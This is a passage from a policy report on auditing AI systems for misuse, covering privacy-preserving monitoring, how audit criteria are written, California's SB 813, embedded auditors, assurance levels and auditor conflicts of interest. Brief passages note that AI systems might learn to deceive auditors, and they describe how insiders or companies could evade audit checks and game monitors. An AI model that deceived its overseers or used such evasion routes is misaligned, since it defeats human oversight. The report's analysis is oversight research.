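The guarantee has other drawbacks. Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania covers fewer topics than a system without it. Urania also protects single conversations, so someone who contributes ten gets much weaker protection. At ε = 1, the factor of 2.7 can rise to about 22,000 for that person. *SHIP* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly release a separate count for each attribute. An auditor might learn how many people asked about malware and how many wrote in Turkish, but not how many did both.

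The summaries can still be useful. In Urania's own tests, evaluators preferred them to summaries made without the privacy guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers used Urania to study what people ask Google's Nano Banana image generator to do, which they say they could not have done by examining users' images.

### Reading less, keeping less and limiting access

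A company that measures only the model's replies has to examine less of its users' own writing. Akpinar and colleagues chose this approach partly so that annotators would handle less sensitive material. The protection is incomplete because a reply often repeats what the user wrote. Replies alone can be enough to detect a chatbot encouraging dependence, but detecting fraud often requires the user's request as well.

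*Validating on synthetic data* lets developers test a monitor without reading anyone's conversations, but they may miss behaviour they did not think to invent. Testing on real conversations from another service can also mislead. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations.

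*Short retention* limits what a thief, a curious employee or the police can obtain. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes business customers' conversations with its most capable models after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. But if investigators learn of a new attack method after three months, they cannot search the deleted records for earlier victims. The EU's six-month minimum for logs from high-risk systems favours investigators more.

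Encryption keeps out anyone without the key, but a monitor still has to read the decrypted text. With confidential computing, it can do this in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods offer stronger guarantees than a written policy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. For example, a wrongful ban is hard to reverse if no employee can read the conversation.

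*Limits on who may query the records* protect users from misuse by insiders. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open the retained conversations, and records each access in a log that they cannot alter. An auditor could check that log for an employee who looked up a former partner. But these limits also mean that fewer people can notice a monitor's mistakes, and outsiders must rely on the company's summaries. Anthropic warns that these summaries tend to exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

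### Is monitoring a form of surveillance?

Supporters of more monitoring argue that deleting records protects offenders at their victims' expense. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says providers need to store data for a time to catch misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. The use of stolen credentials is also hard to notice without a record of how the real customer normally behaves.

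One argument against auditing is that people who expect to be watched will stop asking lawful questions about abuse at home, an illness or a protest. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. The civil liberties and privacy experts they consulted also raised government access to the data as an issue. Once a company stores conversations, police can demand them, and a tool that sorts people by topic could make critics of a government easier to find.

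Tamkin and colleagues answer that Anthropic restricts access, collects summaries instead of full conversations where it can, and built Clio without a way to analyse use by location. These measures reduce the danger, but a company can change its own rules, and a court can order it to keep data longer. Surveillance companies face the same problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

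Technical limits protect privacy better than promises of good conduct, because a company cannot hand over text that it has deleted or cannot decrypt. But this also means the company cannot provide the text when the police have a valid warrant and a victim needs the evidence.

### Customers with a zero-retention promise

Many banks, hospitals and law firms want *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards each prompt and reply after processing it. The provider's software can still screen individual requests but has no history to search. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements even from Clio's safety runs.

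In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models and introduced the 30-day rule. OpenAI announced a competing approach in August, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public beta began in November.

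OpenAI and Anthropic each have a system that lets customers keep conversations on infrastructure they control while the provider's software searches for patterns across them. The systems differ mainly in who receives the warnings. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of the suspected activity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can share the conversations if it wants to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic's system sends warnings to the customer's security team as case files that contain no prompts or replies.

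In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Gogia thinks zero retention makes the customer, rather than the provider, responsible for keeping evidence. Anthropic's software examines a "rolling window" of traffic, but the September announcement did not give the window's length. An attacker who waits long enough between steps might escape notice.

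An auditor can still check a good deal without reading customers' conversations:

- whether the monitor catches seeded test cases in a test account
- whether the encryption keys and access settings match what the provider promised
- how many warnings the monitor raised, and of what kind
- whether anyone opened records without permission

But without the customer's cooperation, the auditor cannot sample unflagged traffic to estimate how much misuse the monitor missed, or read a flagged conversation to check whether the warning was right. If several customers are victims of the same attacker, each may hold only part of the evidence.

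These systems work best when the customer is the victim, as when a criminal has stolen a bank's credentials. If the bank itself is misusing the model, Anthropic's design sends the warning to the bank, which also holds the records and the keys. The monitoring concentrates on cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so it would probably not detect a bank using the model to discriminate against some loan applicants. An auditor needs the bank's decision records, and the legal power to demand them, to investigate that.

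## How audit guidelines are written

Laws and company policies often state a prohibition in a single sentence, such as "the system must not be used to track political dissidents". Before an auditor can judge whether a system complies, someone must decide what the words cover, what counts as evidence and how much failure is acceptable.

### From a prohibition to a criterion

Nobody can verify the rule as written, because random sampling can show that tracking is rare but not that it never happens. One missed session could be enough to get someone arrested. A usable criterion therefore covers what the company does to detect and stop tracking. A company can meet this criterion while some tracking goes unnoticed, so a pass gives less assurance than compliance with the original rule would.

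Key words also need definitions, and published cases are a good way to test them. A guideline might define *tracking* as gathering information on an identifiable person to locate them or monitor their movements, contacts or opinions. It might define a *dissident* as anyone whom a state, or someone working for it, singles out for peaceful political activity, even if the state calls them a criminal or an extremist.

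This wording covers the Chinese user for whom Claude named ten private citizens for "control". It misses the state security bureau that asked for the route of a march in Vancouver, because the request named nobody. It may also miss the Malian platform, which could compile a file on any phone number without singling anyone out. The criterion could close both gaps by also covering political gatherings and tools that let a state compile such files without a court's approval. *Use* would then have to include building a tool as well as running it.

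The table gives one possible version for a company that provides a model. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Wording | Where two auditors could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All use of the model through the company's app or through direct access, including use to build other tools | Whether a tool is still in scope after its owner moves it to another model |
| Control | A monitor reads whole conversations and links related accounts; a trained reviewer examines every flag within 24 hours | Whether a two-minute look counts as an examination |
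| Evidence | Conversations, system instructions, tool calls, account links, alerts and reviewers' decisions from the past 12 months | What to conclude when a customer's contract forbids the company to keep conversations |
| Test | 100 undisclosed cases of tracking and 100 harmless lookalikes, such as a human rights group's list of jailed activists | Whether the cases resemble what real offenders do |
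| Pass mark | Staff stop at least 95 of the tracking cases and restrict no more than 5 of the lookalikes | Whether stopping a case after the model has given half an answer counts |
| Frequency | The monitor runs constantly; the auditor tests every month and within a week of any material change | Whether a change is material |
| Action on failure | The company has 14 days to fix the fault; the auditor downgrades the certificate until the company passes with new cases | Whether the company has fixed the cause or only the symptom |

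Two auditors can also disagree by chance alone. Suppose the company's safeguards stop 93% of such cases, just under the pass mark. An auditor with 100 test cases would still pass the company about 29% of the time, so two auditors with separate sets of cases would disagree about 41% of the time. With 1,000 cases each, they would disagree less than 2% of the time, but that would require writing many more realistic cases.

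Adding more cases to the guidelines does not help when auditors disagree about politics. If a police force asks for the movements of a protest organiser suspected of arson, one auditor may accept the suspicion while another regards it as a pretext. The criterion could require a court order, but courts in some countries readily approve orders against critics. Auditors can narrow such disagreements by publishing difficult decisions with their reasons, so that later auditors treat similar cases alike.

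A police force that runs the system itself needs a separate criterion, because it holds the records.

### What existing guidelines offer

Several organisations have written guidelines that could help an auditor fill in such a table. The best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

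The US standards agency NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the framework dates from 2023, is voluntary and is being updated.

Auditors and researchers have written more specific guidance. ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts pass-or-fail criteria with more than 1,500 contributors, published its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* in 2023. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) states each control an organisation should have and lists steps for checking it. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, appeared in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, it comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the research group founded and chairs. Brackmann's *Keeping AI in Check* proposes SCARPI, a four-phase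 cycle drawn from 57 earlier papers: define scope, collect and assess, reflect and plan, implement.

| Guideline | On misuse | On continuity |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | The organisation assesses its AI risks and chooses controls for them | Internal audits at planned intervals; certifiers normally return every year |
| NIST framework | Advice on identifying, measuring and managing risks | Monitoring throughout a system's life, with no fixed schedule |
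| ForHumanity | Pass-or-fail criteria based mainly on local law | Related certificates must cover the same 12-month period; certifiers can warn or withdraw |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Auditors review how the organisation itself might misuse AI and whether it monitors employees' use of AI agents | An independent audit at least once a year, and further audits after significant changes |
| AEF-1 | Conditions for the evaluator, such as sufficient access and control over the analysis | Applies to each evaluation separately |
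| SCARPI | Aimed at bias and unfairness, with outsiders helping to identify harms | A repeating cycle; a critical failure halts or rolls back the system and starts a new audit at once |

These guidelines may not catch violations of the rule on dissidents. A management audit checks whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them, and a secret police force could pass that test. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines address misuse more directly, because they require the auditor to look at misuse by the organisation and not to rely on the provider's audit alone. But most of their steps require the auditor only to confirm that a policy or process exists, and set no pass mark for how well it works.

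ForHumanity's pass-or-fail criteria would give a clearer verdict, but they follow the laws and shared morals of each jurisdiction. The manual leaves such choices to elected officials, which offers little protection to dissidents in a state without elected officials. Even in a democracy, the certificate might not cover the most likely offenders. One of the manual's examples, based on British data protection law, excludes processing by the intelligence services and law enforcement. The manual does require that the description of an audit's scope not mislead the public, so a certificate would at least have to make such an exclusion clear.

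AEF-1 addresses the quality of the evaluator more than the conduct of the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, applies it by choosing its own methods and refusing to let developers redact unfavourable results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AEF-1 was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems, so it would fit an audit of a police force less well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest miss some cases, such as evaluators with a pending job offer from the company.

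SCARPI has the clearest rule on what to do after a failure, but nobody has yet tried it in a real organisation. An auditor who combined SCARPI with the other guidelines would still have to write most of the criterion on dissidents from scratch.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In an outline for a standard on testing AI, NIST says it will not prescribe particular methods because they are changing too quickly. The alternative is to prescribe methods and keep revising them.

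### Why fixed standards can do harm

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI changes so quickly that a standard nobody updates can be worse than useless. In less than a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new model and added the ability to read and generate images, so a standard written for the 2022 version would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. Developers' internal audits had also not tested for programs such as AutoGPT, which in early 2023 began to combine several copies of a language model to carry out long plans.

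An outdated standard does harm when people rely on it. A company that passes can claim to be safe, and its staff may stop looking for dangers that the standard omits. A numerical limit can also become a target. If the pass mark is 95%, a company whose safeguards stop 99% of tracking has a reason to weaken them when stopping 95% costs less. Manheim and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly test AI systems against simple audits might inadvertently train the systems to deceive auditors.

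Issuing more standards does not solve the problem, because companies and auditors then face overlapping requirements that nobody has the authority to declare obsolete. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a standing AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising how auditors work. Their main model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules and issues guidance when new questions arise. The US workplace safety regulator similarly writes letters that explain how its requirements apply to new situations. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a comparable body for evaluations of general-purpose AI in the European Union.

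The board's guidance would cover the company's data, training, management and safety culture as well as the model. It would also require auditors to report a serious fault even if the company fixed it during the audit, as financial auditors report a material misstatement. Otherwise the company could use the audit as free quality control, and the public would never learn that the company's own checks had failed.

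The argument that AI audit standards can make people less safe rests on reasoning and parallels with other industries, and Manheim and colleagues do not document a case where one did. But the evidence that standards go out of date is strong. According to Brackmann, ISO reviews its standards every five years, while autonomous cyberattacks took ten months to spread from one state-sponsored group to lone individuals.

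### Would a standing board work better?

A board could be slow too, particularly if it consults every interested party. Manheim and colleagues concede that rules and standards for digital securities have not kept up with new products, even though NIST regularly updates its technical work in related fields. A small board can decide faster but has less expertise. When California considered a seven-member commission, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. It preferred established standards bodies, which consult thousands of experts over many years.

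The board can avoid some of this delay by revising a criterion's test cases more often than its definitions. A definition of tracking might last for years and deserves wide consultation. A small technical team can update the test cases every month within the agreed definition.

Industry capture is harder to prevent. Manheim and colleagues criticise standards that companies control, but want companies to participate actively in the board, since engineers know the systems and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. A company that sells to governments might use its seat to argue for a narrow definition of "dissident". Open meetings and published drafts would let outsiders see who asked for the change, but could not stop a majority from adopting it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not solve capture by itself, and they leave its funding and structure, which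 would largely determine its independence, for others to settle.

Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare over time. If a company stops 96 of 100 cases in January and 91 of 100 new ones in June, its safeguards may have weakened or the cases may have become harder. The auditor can find out which by keeping some of January's cases secret and using them again in June. One board would make it easier to compare companies with each other, because they would all face the same criteria at the same time.

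Manheim and colleagues prefer principles to detailed rules, citing accounting research which found that principles lead to better audits. ForHumanity prefers detailed rules because pass-or-fail criteria make results comparable. One criterion can combine the two. In the rule on dissidents, a principle could define tracking so that a company cannot escape through a technicality, and a fixed pass mark could limit the auditor's freedom to excuse a weak result.

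### California's SB 813

California came close to creating a standing board. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a June version of the bill, which would have set up a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. Its seven seats would have included one for civil society and one for workers. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and stricter ones for companies that wanted to go further, and reviewed both at least once a year. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the idea, arguing that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

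Lawmakers dropped the commission before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the commission's work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

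The agency has to convene working groups to identify standards and develop the criteria, and these groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature and regularly revise the criteria. Each designated organisation has to send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which should make differences between auditors easier to spot.

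The law does not require any company to undergo an audit, although a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm caused by AI. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law". An audit of safeguards against tracking dissidents would therefore qualify only if another state law required those safeguards.

The objection about comparability also came up in California. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and a companion law on registering auditors. The association argued that separate Californian rules would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable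 and to accept equivalent reports. How well this works depends on the working groups, which may not produce any criteria for more than a year.

### How companies game criteria

A company that knows the criteria can satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. In the dissident example, it could train its monitor on last month's test cases, so that the monitor recognises the style of the tests but misses a real intelligence officer. It could meet the 24-hour deadline by having reviewers approve hundreds of flags an hour. It could also reclassify borderline cases as "public safety research", which the definition does not cover.

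A leaked test can produce misleading scores even if nobody trains a model on it. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the benchmark's questions and many of the answers. A developer with such access could choose the version of a model that happens to do best on the test.

*Undisclosed tests* are the most direct defence. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks within the organisation and regularly compares models' results on these with their results on the rest. If a company's safeguards stopped 96% of familiar cases but only 78% of secret ones, an auditor would suspect that the company had prepared for the test. SecureBio also puts distinctive pieces of text, called canary strings, in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It reports only overall scores, which prevents developers from working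 on individual tasks.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary government programme in which NIST tests models on data that developers cannot see during training.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work, or for a company to contest an unfair result. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, summarises a Canadian proposal for evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data. Withholding the data works for models an auditor can run on its own computers. But when the auditor tests a live service, every test case passes through the provider's servers and stays in its logs. Once the provider learns which accounts belonged to the auditor, it can read all the test cases, so the auditor needs new test cases for each round.

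*Auditor discretion* helps against tricks that the test writers did not anticipate. An auditor who notices reviewers approving a flag every few seconds should be able to fail the company even if the reviewers met every deadline. But discretion brings back the disagreements that precise criteria should prevent, and lets a company choose a lenient auditor. Requiring auditors to justify every departure from the pass mark in writing and get a second auditor's agreement would limit both problems.

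*Revision after incidents* keeps the criteria tied to what offenders do. After the Malian case, for example, auditors could add a test in which a user asks the model to remove a warrant check from surveillance software. To make such revisions, they need access to information about incidents. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on the leading AI companies to let independent evaluators examine significant cases of real-world harm.

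Revising audit guidelines in response to abuse always happens after someone has suffered, and Manheim and colleagues warn against waiting for proof that a type of abuse has occurred before auditing for it. They also suggest that auditors be suspicious of a company that has found no safety failures of its own, because a responsible company's checks should find some.

### Who speaks for the people harmed

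People whom a government tracks with AI are neither the AI company's customers nor the auditor's clients, and they may never learn about the audit. Manheim and colleagues observe that standards bodies rarely include people harmed by algorithms. They want these people to have a continuing role, because a single consultation cannot cover harms that appear later.

The June version of SB 813 reserved seats for civil society and workers, but the final law guarantees places in the working groups only to company engineers and safety experts. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but it doesn't have to. SCARPI involves journalists, researchers and users from the first phase, when the auditor decides which harms to look for. Outsiders who see only a finished draft can dispute its wording, but they may be too late to add a missing harm.

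Dissidents may be unable to attend a public hearing safely, and a government could send an informer to a private one. Exile groups, press freedom organisations and lawyers who defend activists could represent them. These representatives might know, for instance, that a government finds critics abroad by watching their relatives at home, which the definition of tracking above would miss if the relatives were not politically active. They could also advise on whether warning a victim would help or increase the danger.

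To have real influence, these representatives would need the power to propose test cases and demand a revision when a new form of tracking appears. They should help write the definitions, but only a few trusted people should see the undisclosed tests. If those tests leaked, governments that track dissidents would learn how to avoid detection.

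## Who audits, with what access, and who pays

Auditors need access to the evidence and the freedom to report what they find, but few have both. Internal teams have the access but less freedom than outsiders, whose freedom also depends on who pays them.

### Four kinds of auditor

*Internal audit teams* can search a company's logs at any time, so they are well placed to find user misuse that the monitors missed. They can also catch an employee who breaks the company's rules, such as a recruiter who secretly filters out older applicants, but they are much less likely to expose a practice that their own managers want.

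Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to give credible assurance on its own, and they illustrate the danger with a case from aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were responsible for representing the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role than Brundage and colleagues do, where they complement the work of internal teams "where appropriate".

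Hired third parties can test safeguards against user misuse, preferably through ordinary accounts. If the company knows which accounts belong to the auditor, the test shows little about how the company would treat an offender who spreads an attack over several accounts.

Hired auditors can also find deployer misuse if the organisation opens its records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tests a new audit method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The method, which includes interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, identified problems specific to each system. However, an employer that deliberately discriminates is unlikely to volunteer for such an audit. In audits for developer misuse, the contract limits what the auditor sees, and a company can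 exclude its riskier internal models from the contract.

*Government inspectors* can have the legal power to demand records, which gives them the best chance of finding deployer misuse by private firms. They are a poor check on another part of their own government, such as a security service. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, though companies took part voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing. They prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly so that no single institution controls all scrutiny of AI.

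*Embedded auditors* work inside the company, with at least the access of an ordinary employee. US regulators already oversee nuclear power plants and the most important financial institutions this way. Embedded auditors have the best chance of finding misuse by the developer because they can watch managers make decisions and hear about systems that aren't publicly documented. But they would learn little about a customer that runs a model on its own machines.

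| Auditor | User misuse | Deployer misuse | Developer misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Good, through constant access to logs | Can catch staff who break the rules; weak if management chose the practice | Can catch a rogue insider; unlikely to expose the company's leaders |
| Hired third party | Can test safeguards and sample records | Good if the deployer opens its decision records | Only within the agreed scope |
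| Government inspector | Can demand records about a suspected case | Strong against private firms; weak against the same government | Depends on legal powers and technical skill |
| Embedded auditor | Good at the provider | Weak, unless the auditor works at the deployer | Best chance, if the auditor stays independent |

### The dispute over embedded auditors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies that build the most capable models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to what its own risk teams have, and could publish their findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* notes that key AI companies have since committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, and discusses how to make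 the results useful.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He argues that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But auditors who work and socialize with those people may come to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could rotate the auditors, but each new one would need time to learn who knows what.

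Amodei's plan would also let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. An outsider could partly remedy this by checking what the company has removed. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

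The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum proposes that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control, and that AI companies neither own them nor give them other significant business. It also proposes that each company admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. If one team grew too friendly with the company, another team's dissent might reveal it.

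### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report also need to know how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
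|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Replies from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of the company's statements, including that it has disclosed the relevant systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Part of the internal workings of key models; samples of logs and training data; records of incidents, decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
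| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full internal workings of all models; continuous monitoring; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records across the company, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade checks or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

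Suppose an insider strips the safeguards from a copy of a model so that a foreign state can use it. An AAL-1 auditor would examine the public system and could truthfully report no problem. An AAL-2 auditor might find the copy if it appeared in the sampled records or a colleague mentioned it in an interview. An AAL-3 auditor could look anywhere and would probably notice a large undisclosed training run, but removing safeguards may need only a small one. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden jobs run by people determined to deceive the auditor.

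Auditors need less access to detect misuse by users. An AAL-1 auditor can establish that a model will write working attack code and that a filter fails to stop it. An AAL-2 auditor also sees the company's records of earlier incidents, which help show whether staff respond properly.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided large investments began soon.

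The main obstacle to the higher levels is proving that auditors have seen everything important. Someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature with a small change. Ruling out such acts requires evidence about the whole company, and a conclusion can become false moments after the auditor reaches it. The auditor would also need constant access to the company's most valuable secrets, including the model's parameters, and each additional person with access could leak them. Eventually, auditors may also have to allow for AI systems that try to deceive them.

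### Technical aids for continuous access

Under one proposal, a data centre would send the auditor a small, regular signal through a *data diode*, a link that carries information in only one direction. The signal could show, for example, whether the data centre's machines are still running the audited model. The company and the auditor would agree in advance on what it contains. Because the link is one-way, a hacker who broke into the auditor's computers could not use it to send commands to the data centre.

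The diode protects the company's secrets, but it does not stop the company from falsifying a measurement before it enters the link. Auditors therefore also need tamper-resistant equipment at the source, and independent teams should try to trick it.

*Compute accounting* compares the computing power a company has with the amount its disclosed jobs used. Suppose a data centre can supply 100,000 chip-days a month and the audited jobs account for 98,000. Hidden jobs can have used at most the remaining 2,000, which would be too little to train a large new model but might be enough to alter an existing one.

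With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. It first commits to a digital fingerprint of its model, like those in a hash chain, so that it cannot secretly swap in another one later. It could then prove that the fingerprinted model has a certain property without handing it over. Such proofs still need too much computation for practical use at scale.

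*Secure enclaves*, sealed areas of a processor, can hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company at the same time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a framework called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

All these tools are better at showing which model is running than what people are doing with it. A government agency could track its critics using the exact model that the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues' simpler suggestions, such as bounties for whistleblowers who reveal what the company left out, may help more against that kind of misuse.

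### How a company can shop for leniency

AI companies usually choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* notes that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select. Banning payment for favourable results does not make these assessors independent, because they may still hope to be hired again next year.

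Shopping for an auditor can work even if every auditor is honest. In the earlier example of a criterion on tracking dissidents, a company whose safeguards fell just below the pass mark had a 29% chance of passing a test with 100 cases. If it hired three auditors, each using separate cases, its chance of passing at least one audit would be about 64%. It could then publish that report and withhold the others. Companies should therefore have to disclose each audit they commission before its results are known.

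Other business with the client can also compromise an auditor. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both contracts by auditing honestly, and some of its auditors' work involved checking systems that the firm had helped design.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about the White House accord with AI companies, which calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord does leave these points undefined, but her remedy warrants caution because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if accreditation became a requirement.

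Non-profits face similar pressures, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to the next model. Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' standard AEF-1 cannot prevent this, that it does not cover recent employment or past consulting, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

### Remedies and their record in finance

A *cooling-off period* bars people from moving directly between an AI company and its auditor. This makes it harder for the company to reward a lenient auditor with a job. It also excludes some experts from auditing, and they are already scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit.

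A *limit on revenue from one client* makes the auditor less dependent on that client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that charges $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in total fees to stay within 10%. If it did only these audits, it would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers that want one. AI auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors with plenty of other work.

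*Pooled funding* keeps companies from paying their auditors directly. Companies could pay a levy into a fund, which a regulator or independent body would use to pay the auditors. That body should also assign the auditors, because a company that picked its own could still look for a lenient one. Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they have less reason to care about harms that never lead to a claim, such as the surveillance of dissidents abroad.

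A *body that audits auditors* could repeat a sample of audits with the same access, fine careless firms and withdraw their accreditation. One US model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit version for AI, which could offer higher pay than a government agency. Governments would approve its standards, and a significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

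Financial auditing offers only modest encouragement. According to Brundage and colleagues, Sarbanes–Oxley reduced some conflicts between consulting and auditing, but auditors still depend on their clients. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for inattention to detail and for box-ticking that could miss systemic problems. The repeated criticism may mean that the inspectors are doing their job, that the auditors are not improving, or both. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results, and publishing the terms of an audit may help. There is little evidence on how well audits work when someone other than the client pays.

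Financial audits also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, though the public often believes they guarantee there was none. This weakness matters more for misuse than for ordinary safety failures, because people who misuse AI often hide it. An AI audit should state whether the auditor looked for deception or assumed there was none.

### Registering and licensing auditors

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that California's AB 1405 creates an AI Auditor Registry and forbids unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. The law works alongside SB 813, under which the state will develop standards for auditors. Customers and regulators can use the register to see who is in the market, but registration does not show that an auditor is competent or independent.

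Virginia is considering whether to license independent auditors. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the idea and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and testified in favour of third-party standards in California, expects licensing to attract new auditing firms to Virginia. An expensive licence could also exclude small organisations.

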